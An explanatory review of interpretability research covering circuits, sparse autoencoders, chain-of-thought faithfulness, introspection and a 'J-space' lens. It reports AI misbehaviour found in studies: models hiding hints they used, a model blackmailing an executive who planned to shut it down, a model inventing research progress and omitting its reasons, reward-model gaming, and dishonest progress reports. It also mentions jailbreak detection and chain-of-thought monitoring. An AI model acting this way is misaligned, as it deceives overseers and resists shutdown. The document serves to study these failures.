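Studies of language models suggest that a network's behavior can sometimes have more than one explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs used to search for circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, and found circuits that differed in structure but were interchangeable in function. Such differences would be fairly harmless, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that more than one subset could be sufficient. This happened more often when the model's confidence in its answer was low.

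The explanation also depends on the level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components, such as whole blocks of neurons, were consistent for a given task but looked much the same for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but inconsistent within it.

### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders hope to avoid arbitrary choices of this kind by letting training find the features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the features depend on the autoencoder's starting weights. They trained two autoencoders on activations from one layer of a small language model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed.

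The two lists of features have no common order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them up to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. They did the pairing twice, once using the weights that detect features and once using the directions that rebuild the activations. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees) each time. The autoencoders shared 42% of their 32,768 features. On Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only 30%.

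Training more autoencoders slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart. With nine, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Someone who trained only one autoencoder could easily miss such a feature.

The result depends partly on the type of autoencoder. Most of Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders kept a fixed number of the strongest features for each input and set the rest to zero. Those that used a sparsity penalty instead were more consistent. Earlier studies with smaller dictionaries of that type had found that more than 90% of features were shared, and *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Longer training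 increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it, which is discouraging because large models seem to need large dictionaries.

The language model was the same throughout, so these differences come from the sparse autoencoders and do not show that the model lacks definite features. Paulo and Belrose conclude only that a sparse autoencoder divides up the activations in a useful way, and does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

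*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a more encouraging account of what varies. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but most features reappeared in nearly all of them or, less often, in almost none. The stable features contributed most to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Removing unstable features barely affected either, even when the researchers removed four times as many because they were active less often.

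The unstable features differed from one autoencoder to the next, but together they covered much the same region of the activations, so they were not simply noise. Similarly, two maps can describe one field with grids set at different angles, and both can be correct even though the grid lines are not features of the field. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new autoencoders from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, these rebuilt the activations almost as well as ordinary autoencoders, which is a good reason to trust a feature more if it recurs. But that result is an average over many texts, so it is weak evidence about a rare feature that might matter a great deal in one decision.

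### Matching any network to any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues matched the steps of an algorithm to groups of neurons. In large networks, information is usually spread over many neurons, so researchers first convert a layer's activations into a new set of numbers and look for the steps there. The conversion rule, called an alignment map, must be reversible. To test a match, they replace some of the new numbers with those from another input, convert the result back into activations and run the rest of the network. If the output is always what the algorithm would give after the corresponding swap, they call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

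Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is trivial if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, because any algorithm for a task will then match any network that performs it. The proof makes four further assumptions: the possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as sentences can; different inputs produce different activations at every layer; for every layer and every output, some setting of that layer's activations produces that output; and the network has room to place the algorithm's steps in the right order.

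If every input produces different activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input from them. It can then convert any swap into activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. Because the map itself is then carrying out the algorithm, the test doesn't show how the network computes its output.

Such a map might exist in theory but be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and a simple algorithm that checks whether the repeated name came first or second and outputs the other name. With a complicated map, the algorithm perfectly matched language models with random weights on test sentences. The theorem does not cover these models, because they cannot do the task. Since the models were untrained, it would be unreasonable to conclude that they were using the algorithm.

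### Choosing between accounts

One reply is to allow only simple maps. Linear maps, whose outputs are weighted sums of the activations, produced a nearly perfect match only after the model had been trained. Their success also roughly followed the model's ability at the task. A good test should behave this way, but the linear maps sometimes did better than the model itself, so they may also have learned part of the task.

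Restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that networks store information in a linear form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says that nobody has found an exception among the causal variables of pretrained large language models, though it cites small networks that store information in other ways after being trained to repeat sequences. The lack of exceptions is only moderate evidence for the assumption, because researchers who search with linear maps will mostly find linear representations.

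Another reply is to require correct predictions on new inputs. A map that Sutter and colleagues trained on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with different names. This test detects a map that has only memorised its examples, but it can't distinguish between accounts of "exclusive or", because each one already covers all four inputs.

A stricter test would require an explanation to predict the activations themselves. Describing a neuron as an OR gate specifies only whether its activation is high or low, which leaves room for rival explanations. Nanda and colleagues' formulas for the addition network gave actual values for most of its neurons, which is much harder to do by luck. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it would take a miracle for a badly wrong explanation to predict every layer. Their argument is stronger for explanations that predict actual values than for any of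 the 45,543 interpretations.

Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting several explanations. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and few people worry about which is true. Accepting several explanations seems reasonable when they describe a network at different levels, as with the addition networks, or when an engineer only needs to know which change will fix a fault. It is less satisfactory when a bank's network rejected an applicant because of her age according to one explanation and because of her income according to another.

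He and colleagues worked out when experiments can settle a claim about how a network works. They measure how far the results expected from the network differ from those expected if the claim were false, taking the false alternative that is hardest to tell apart. If D is this difference per intervention, in units of information, and α is the acceptable risk of confirming a false claim, then:

average number of interventions needed ≥ ln(1/α) / D

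Suppose the claim is that copying two particular heads switches the answer more than 90% of the time, and α is 5%. If the true rate is 95%, D is 0.0167 and confirming the claim takes at least 180 interventions on average. If the true rate is 91%, it takes at least 5,200. If D is zero, no number of interventions is enough.

Whether researchers can identify one correct explanation of a network depends on what they can examine. He and colleagues built two networks, one with feedback between its units and one a simple chain. For every input, the two networks' outputs after a certain delay had the same probabilities, so nobody could tell the networks apart from the inputs and those outputs. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right network after about 17 trials.

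They also tested claims about seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights, and confirmed 220 of 223, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. Most of these claims were that a small set of heads is sufficient, which leaves open whether another set would also be sufficient. But in each of the five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seed, they checked every pair of heads and found exactly one pair that passed the 90% threshold. So a narrow enough question about a network can have a single answer, though this one identifies which heads carry the name, not how the model chose it.

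To decide between two rival accounts of the same decision, researchers would need an intervention for which the accounts predict different results. If they could prove that no such intervention exists, no experiment could decide between the accounts, and the choice would depend on which was more useful. The "exclusive or" network would be a good place to look for such an intervention, because it has only six hidden neurons and researchers could set them to values that no input produces. A difference that appeared only at those values might be of little interest to someone affected by the network's decisions, since the network would never reach those values in use.

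## Whether a model's stated reasons are the causes of its answers

When researchers add a hint to a question and the hint changes a language model's answer, they know one cause of that answer and can check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

### Planted hints

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 biased prompts that asked them to reason step by step through multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was "A", and in another, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, because the models often chose the wrong answer that the prompt favoured. The researchers read 426 explanations of such answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

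The model's stated reasoning changed to fit its answer. One question was whether it is plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without a bias in the prompt, the model wrote that the eighteen is part of a football pitch and answered yes. When the prompt was biased towards "implausible", it wrote that the phrase probably came from American football or golf.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave reasoning models the same questions with and without a hint. Some of the six kinds of hint were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Others contained information the model should not have used, such as an answer obtained through unauthorised access. They counted a hint as used if the model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, and they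 corrected for switches expected by chance.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Both mentioned hints less often on harder questions. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

These hints were easy to use, however. A model can follow "the answer is C" without any working, so its written reasoning need not mention the hint. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to reason through a hint to benefit from it, its chain of thought almost always included that reasoning.

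This is a good defence of monitoring, since Korbak and colleagues mainly want to catch plans too complicated for a model to carry out without writing out its reasoning. It is less useful for finding the reason for a decision. A model can use a surname or postcode on a loan application as easily as a hint that "the answer is C", and these details could influence its decision without appearing in its reasoning.

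How much a model needs to write, or tends to write, can also change. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than that of earlier models. Results from 2025 models may therefore not hold for newer ones.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

A model can also give a false explanation when nobody has planted a hint. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs and interventions to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One uses the rough size of each number to estimate that the sum is about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Later features combine these results to get 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method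 of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, and it would produce the same correct answers, but neither of the two paths in the model's computation carries a 1.

The researchers suggested that the model had learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding. Nisbett and Wilson said much the same about people's explanations of their choices.

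### Inserting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether a model's reports about its internal state can depend on that state. He created the state himself, so he knew what the model should report. He recorded how the model's activations differed when it processed a concept, such as text in capital letters, then added that difference to its activations during an unrelated conversation. In that conversation, he told the model that he might have injected a thought and asked whether it noticed one. When he added the difference for capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed a thought related to loudness or shouting.

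Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in only about 20% of trials, even at the best layer and strength. But it gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so a habit of always reporting something can't explain its successes. In the successful trials, it also reported a thought before writing anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own output.

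In a second experiment, the model's task was closer to explaining a decision. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as though it were the model's reply, and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called it an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier activations, it more often said it had meant to write the word and gave a reason. It was therefore using its earlier activations to judge whether the word was its own, which is a simple kind of introspection. But it invented the reason, as the volunteers did when they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

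### Two checkpoints of one model

A correct report can still be a coincidence, so Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tested where accurate reports come from. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character has five hidden weights, one for each quality of the product, and prefers the product with the higher score:

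score = Σ weightᵢ × (valueᵢ − minimumᵢ) / (maximumᵢ − minimumᵢ)

Suppose Gregor Samsa gives a washing machine's noise a weight of −100 and its capacity a weight of +50, and ignore the other three qualities. A machine that is 0.2 of the way up the range for noise and 0.3 for capacity scores −20 + 15 = −5. A louder, bigger one, at 0.6 for noise and 0.9 for capacity, scores −60 + 45 = −15, so he prefers the first.

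The training data contained the choices but not the weights. Because the weights were random, common sense about washing machines would not help the model report them. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighed each quality, from −100 to 100. They also used its choices to estimate the weights it was actually using. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match, for two checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

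| Checkpoint | Match between choices and hidden weights | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to report its preferences long after it had learned to act on them, although nobody had trained it to report them. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about as well but never learned to report their preferences accurately, and two of them tended to report the opposite of the preferences they acted on.

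Whether a model can report a preference seems to depend on where it stores it. When the researchers removed what training had added, layer by layer, the later checkpoint responded five or six layers earlier than the other, out of 64. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores it early enough for its existing machinery for verbal reports to use. To support this, they trained a 14-billion-weight model with 40 layers. Its reports were inaccurate when training could change every layer, but markedly more accurate when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20.

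They then tested whether choosing and reporting use the same parts of the model. For each of 32 new characters, they trained two small add-on modules called adapters, one on each checkpoint. Both adapters chose well, but only the one on the later checkpoint reported accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured the similarity between the two patterns, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the adapters that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the adapters that reported accurately, but on layer 49 in the others.

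These are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues also checked them by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the adapter on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the adapter's effect.

This is some of the best evidence that an accurate self-report can share a cause with the behaviour it describes. But all the accurate reporters were built on one checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones on the other, so some other difference between the checkpoints might have contributed. The similarity scores also varied widely and overlapped between the groups, so the method cannot show whether a particular model's report is trustworthy. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a correct confabulator, meaning that its report is right but comes from a process unconnected with its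 choices. The preferences tested, each made of five numbers, are also far simpler than most reasons.

### The Jacobian lens

A single preference is a small part of what a model represents. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried to find everything a model represents in a form it could put into words. They mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5.

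Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model writes, either immediately or later. A Jacobian is a table of such rates of change. The researchers calculated one at many positions in a thousand texts and took the average:

J = average of ∂(final activations at this token or a later one) / ∂(activations at this layer)

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

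Here h stands for the activations they want to read, W is the model's own conversion from final activations to a score for every token in its vocabulary, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging matters because an internal state can have many different effects in one text. A state that represents a spider might lead the model to write "eight" in one place and "web" in another. Over a thousand texts, these specific effects usually cancel out, leaving the general tendency to write "spider" at some point.

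This gives one direction in the activations for each token in the vocabulary. In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions are typically active at once. The J-space consists of the patterns that can be formed by combining a small number of these directions, and it accounts for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

*J-Space* (2026), an explainer published on Hugging Face, reproduces a reading of the layers of Gemma 3 4B. For a sentence beginning "the animal that spins webs has", the top word in layers 22 to 24 of 34 was "spiders", although the word "spider" was not in the prompt. In later layers, the top words were body parts such as "legs" and "claws".

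### What a model can report

To find out whether these words affect the answer, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one word's direction for another's in the activations. If the activations contain 3 units of the "soccer" direction and none of "rugby", the swap leaves 0 units of "soccer" and 3 of "rugby", and changes nothing else. They asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the answer, but after the swap Claude answered "rugby".

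They did the same with questions that need an unstated intermediate step. When the question was how many legs the animal that spins webs has, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, a swap produced the answer that matched the new intermediate step 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

One objection is that the "spider" direction might already contain a little of "8", so swapping it would change the answer directly. In that case, swapping the animals should work at the same layers as swapping the numbers. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the animals took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%, as expected if the model identifies the animal first and then retrieves its number of legs.

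They also measured each concept without the lens and split the result into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space held only 6% to 7% of the variance in the naming experiment and about 10% to 15% in the two-step questions. The table shows how often swapping each part worked. In the naming experiment, a swap worked if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. In the two-step questions, the answer that matched the new concept had to be the model's most likely answer.

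| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

So the model uses largely the same small part of its activations to name an item and to work out a two-step answer. A truthful explanation would need this overlap. If a model writes that it thought of a spider, and the J-space represents a spider, the same internal state could have caused both the statement and the answer.

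Another example comes from a safety test in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model wrote that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of the 180 runs. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it wrote that the scenario was a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The suspicion it reported was therefore part of the cause of its good behaviour, but not all of it, since the model still refused in most runs on the ground that blackmail is wrong.

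A model can hold something in reportable form and still leave it out of its answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore overstates when it says that if you ask Claude what it is thinking about, it will tell you what is in the J-space. During an audit, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results that alleged misconduct by Anthropic. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading them. Its reply described invented research progress and did not mention the results or its reason for omitting them, though it could have given that reason.

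### What fails without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole. They removed the ten most active lens directions at each token, over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was already likely to write next. In the most severe version, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero.

The model still did about as well as before at judging whether a text was positive or negative, spotting ungrammatical sentences, finding answers in a passage and answering questions in a multiple-choice exam. But it scored well below an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets.

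The results on school math problems support METR's objection to the hint experiments. Suppression did much less harm when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. A model that writes down an intermediate result has less need to hold it in the J-space, so its text is more likely to contain the steps it depends on.

Suppressing the J-space also changed how models described their own experience. They still wrote fluently, but in flatter, more mechanical language. Their descriptions of how an imagined person felt while waiting for bad news changed in the same way. The J-space therefore supports writing about experience in general, and the result is not evidence that a model's descriptions of its own experience are accurate.

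### What happens outside it

The clearest evidence of processing outside the J-space comes from passages in Spanish that never named the language. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space and gave the model several tasks:

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
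| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The pattern was much the same across eight passages. After the swap, the model could continue a passage in Spanish while wrongly reporting that the language was French. It must still have been using correct information about the language to write the Spanish.

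In another experiment, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires counting characters. It broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers there did not move the breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

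This makes it hard to interpret a model's answers about its automatic processes. If someone asks a model why it began a new line, the question may bring the count into the J-space. The model could then correctly reply that the line was full. But it would base that reply on a version of the count it produced for the question, while a different version had determined the line break. The model might therefore have given the same reason even if something else had caused the break.

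### The invited commentaries

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the study, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory that inspired it. In that theory, most of the brain's processing is unconscious, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many specialised systems can read. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene and Naccache consider the J-space a close parallel to this workspace, but note that Claude has no body, no lasting memory of its conversations and little of the brain's continuous feedback.

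They also point out that people can introspect mainly on slow, step-by-step thinking and often make up explanations for the rest. They think the J-space may have the same limitation and cite the addition case as an example, but say this is not yet well documented. The comparison fits another result from Gurnee and colleagues. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive layers. A model might therefore be able to report truthfully that it went from 21 to 42, but not how it added 4 and 17.

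Patrick Butlin and colleagues accept that some of the model's representations have a special role in reports and reasoning, but they are less sure that these form a single workspace. The model may use separate mechanisms to make some representations available for arithmetic and others for creative writing. If so, showing that a model can report its reasoning about spiders would be only weak evidence that it can report its reasoning about a patient. Most of the group work at Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems might be conscious, and they remain highly uncertain whether language models have experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question, and a model's explanation could be faithful whether or not the model has experiences.

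Neel Nanda, who led the study of the addition network and now leads a research team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main findings on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives a useful approximation of it, but he expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that are not there. On some of the prompts he examined in Qwen, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, so the evidence for separate steps was less clear than in Claude.

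Nanda also notes that the lens shows which quantities a model is using but little about how it computes them. Gurnee and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates the three. The lens also has directions only for single tokens, so it may miss concepts that take several words to express. Their swaps often failed too. When they replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in 16 kinds of question, the model gave the answer matching the replacement in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Number swaps failed especially often, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in a way the lens does not capture.

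### Which decisions a model could report truthfully

A model is most likely to be able to explain a decision when that decision depends on an intermediate conclusion it could name. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, the model had to choose A or B after learning whether its last choice had made it happy or sad. Before it answered, the lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch", and swapping them reversed the choice. If the model had said that it decided to switch because its last choice made it sad, at least the decision to switch would have been a cause of its answer.

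It is more doubtful that a model's stated reasons are the causes of its quick classifications. The model could still judge the sentiment of a text with its J-space heavily suppressed, so the judgement probably depended on information that was not in a form it could report. A model that sorts loan applications in one pass may likewise add up many weak clues without reaching any intermediate conclusion it could name. It could still write a sensible explanation that helps people predict its decisions, as the explanations tested by Mayne and colleagues did. But the explanation would describe what usually matters in such cases, and might leave out what decided a particular application.

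Asking a model to write out its reasoning before it decides could get it to state more of what led to the decision, but the hint experiments show that a model can still leave out a clue that was easy to use. Training may help more. Atkinson and colleagues' model became able to report preferences it had previously only acted on, and their experiments with frozen layers suggest that developers could encourage this by controlling where a model stores what it learns.

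Training a model in what to say can also change what it does. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to give honest reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. They then tested it without interruptions, in conversations that already contained a fabricated software bug. The training lowered the dishonesty score of its progress reports from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 is the most dishonest. When the researchers removed the model's internal directions for words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22, while the same removal had no effect on the untrained model. On a second test of deception, removing such directions undid only part of the improvement. The words the model had learned to use in its reflections therefore also affected its behaviour when nobody asked it to reflect.

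Researchers could directly test the stated reason for a particular decision. If the output of a lender's model gives an applicant's income as the reason for rejecting her, they could change how the model represents her income in the J-space and see whether the decision and the explanation change. If both change, income was probably a cause of the decision and the explanation reflected it. If only the explanation changes, the decision did not depend on that representation, and the applicant should not rely on the explanation.

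## How much of a large network has been explained

Nanda and colleagues could account for nearly everything their small addition network did. The clearest estimate for a commercial language model comes from Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). It reports that attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

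The researchers chose the prompts and decided for themselves when an explanation was satisfying, so this result does not mean that they could explain a quarter of the model. They also say that even their successful explanations capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. For instance, when they looked for signs that Claude plans its rhymes in advance, they found features for the planned word in about half of the poems. In the other half, either Claude did not plan the rhyme or the method failed to detect the plan.

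### What attribution graphs leave out

In one successful case, Claude completed the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the output changed to "Sacramento", so Claude did use the state as an intermediate step. But the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, as if Claude had partly memorised the answer. The researchers found parallel routes of this kind for almost every prompt they studied, and their simplified diagrams often omit them.

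The graphs also describe a substitute for Claude, built from 30 million features. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of Anthropic's companion paper on the method, the largest substitute's top prediction for the next token matched the original model's on only 50% of prompts. Nobody can interpret the corrections that make up the difference for each prompt, and the graphs don't explain the attention patterns, which are held fixed.

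Lindsey and colleagues check the graphs by changing features in Claude itself, but some of these checks prove little because the technique fixes activations up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that certain effects before that layer will match the graph. The researchers rely most on changes in the model's final output.

In one case, the method gave researchers some control over a fault. They studied a model that had learned to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. One known bias of these programs was to give higher scores to poems followed by an extra rhyme about the poem itself. Suppressing the features related to such biases reduced the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%. The result is useful, but the researchers already knew which biases to look for.

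Lindsey and colleagues warn that safety auditors should draw only a modest conclusion if the method finds nothing wrong with a model. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and her method would find such a goal 25% of the time. If she finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7% (0.075 / 0.975). If her method would find the goal 95% of the time, the chance would fall to about 0.6%.

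### Sparse autoencoders and a simpler classifier

Incomplete methods can still be worth using if they do something that simpler ones cannot. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether this was true of sparse autoencoders, which had been the focus of much of the field's effort. They compared sparse autoencoders with a simpler method, a linear probe, at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the prompt as harmful if the total is high enough.

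The researchers trained their classifiers on 4,046 prompts. Some were harmful requests with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's refusals. Others, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question, only looked harmful. Another 3,850 prompts came from different sources and used different jailbreaks and disguises. The researchers expected classifiers that used only a few autoencoder features to do well on these unfamiliar prompts, because they would have less chance to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

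| | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, area under the curve | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss of performance when a probe reads the autoencoder's reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| The same loss, with an autoencoder trained further on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The linear probe was nearly perfect everywhere. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training prompts. One that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, where the researchers had expected it to do better. The losses in the table suggest this is partly because the autoencoder discards information that matters mostly for unfamiliar cases.

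The autoencoders did help in another way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of their features seemed to respond to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected this before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could identify such patterns about as well. They added in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that better reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness.

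Smith and colleagues gave autoencoder research a lower priority but kept autoencoders as a tool. That decision was reasonable for detection, but a linear probe explains very little. It shows that the activations contain information about harmful intent, but not which concepts make up that information or whether the model uses it. Smith and colleagues note that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder could not represent it with a short list of features.

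### Features in untrained networks

Researchers often judge an autoencoder by whether its features have clear meanings. A language model describes a feature, then uses that description to predict which words in other texts activate the feature. The feature gets a high score if the predictions are accurate.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this score the way Adebayo and colleagues had tested heat maps. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies that had random weights and so had learned nothing. In many settings the trained models and the random copies got similar scores, especially for the larger models. Scores were close to guessing only in a control that represented each word with new random numbers every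 time it appeared.

A random network can produce describable features because it still passes on information about the input word. A feature that activates only for the word "serendipitous" is easy to describe and can arise without training. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as features for abstract concepts should, while those in the random copies still responded to only one or a few.

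This result shows that a high average score is weak evidence that researchers have found something the network learned, but it does not show that autoencoder features are illusions.

### Reading a property and controlling it

Even a property that the network has learned may have no effect on a particular answer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish three questions about, for example, a model's refusal of harmful requests:

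- Do certain activations go together with refusals?
- Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses?
- For one prompt that the model answered, what change would have made it refuse?

An accurate probe shows that a model's activations predict a refusal, but not that they cause it, because something in an earlier layer might cause both. *Representation Without Control* (2026) notes that a readable signal may even be a by-product that nothing later in the network depends on. Researchers can sometimes explain why a model made a particular decision by rerunning the same prompt with an activation changed, but the explanation may not hold for other prompts.

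Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, compared reading a signal inside a model with using it to control the model. From the fifth layer on, a linear probe could tell perfectly whether a prompt was about something real or invented. The direction that carried this signal was at about 83 degrees to the direction that produced a refusal. A developer might try to make the model decline questions about invented things by pushing its activations along the first direction, but because the cosine of the angle is 0.12, a push of 1 unit moves them only 0.12 units along the refusal direction.

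In Gemma 2 2B, turning the push by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction partly closed the gap. The model then refused 73% and 60% of questions in two new categories, with 1.8% false positives. However, the researchers had to know the refusal direction already to choose which way to turn the push.

The gap may partly reflect crude tools. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a model's activations distinguished agreeing with a fact from merely complying with the user, but that a simple shift in those activations could not change one without the other. The paper did not settle whether changing individual attention heads could separate them. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that representations in the Pythia models could be read earlier in training than they began to affect the models' output, although a replication on another family of models gave only weak support.

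### Whether a large network can have a short explanation

All these methods might be early attempts at an achievable goal, or they might be failing because the goal is unrealistic. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue for the second view in the AI Frontiers article that compares networks to the weather. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short explanation were possible, they argue, developers could probably have built a much smaller model.

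They add that a summary leaves out unusual cases. Much of a large model's complexity handles inputs that no simple rule covers. Those are often the inputs where failures are dangerous and people most need an explanation, but an explanation that covers only typical cases would be least reliable on them.

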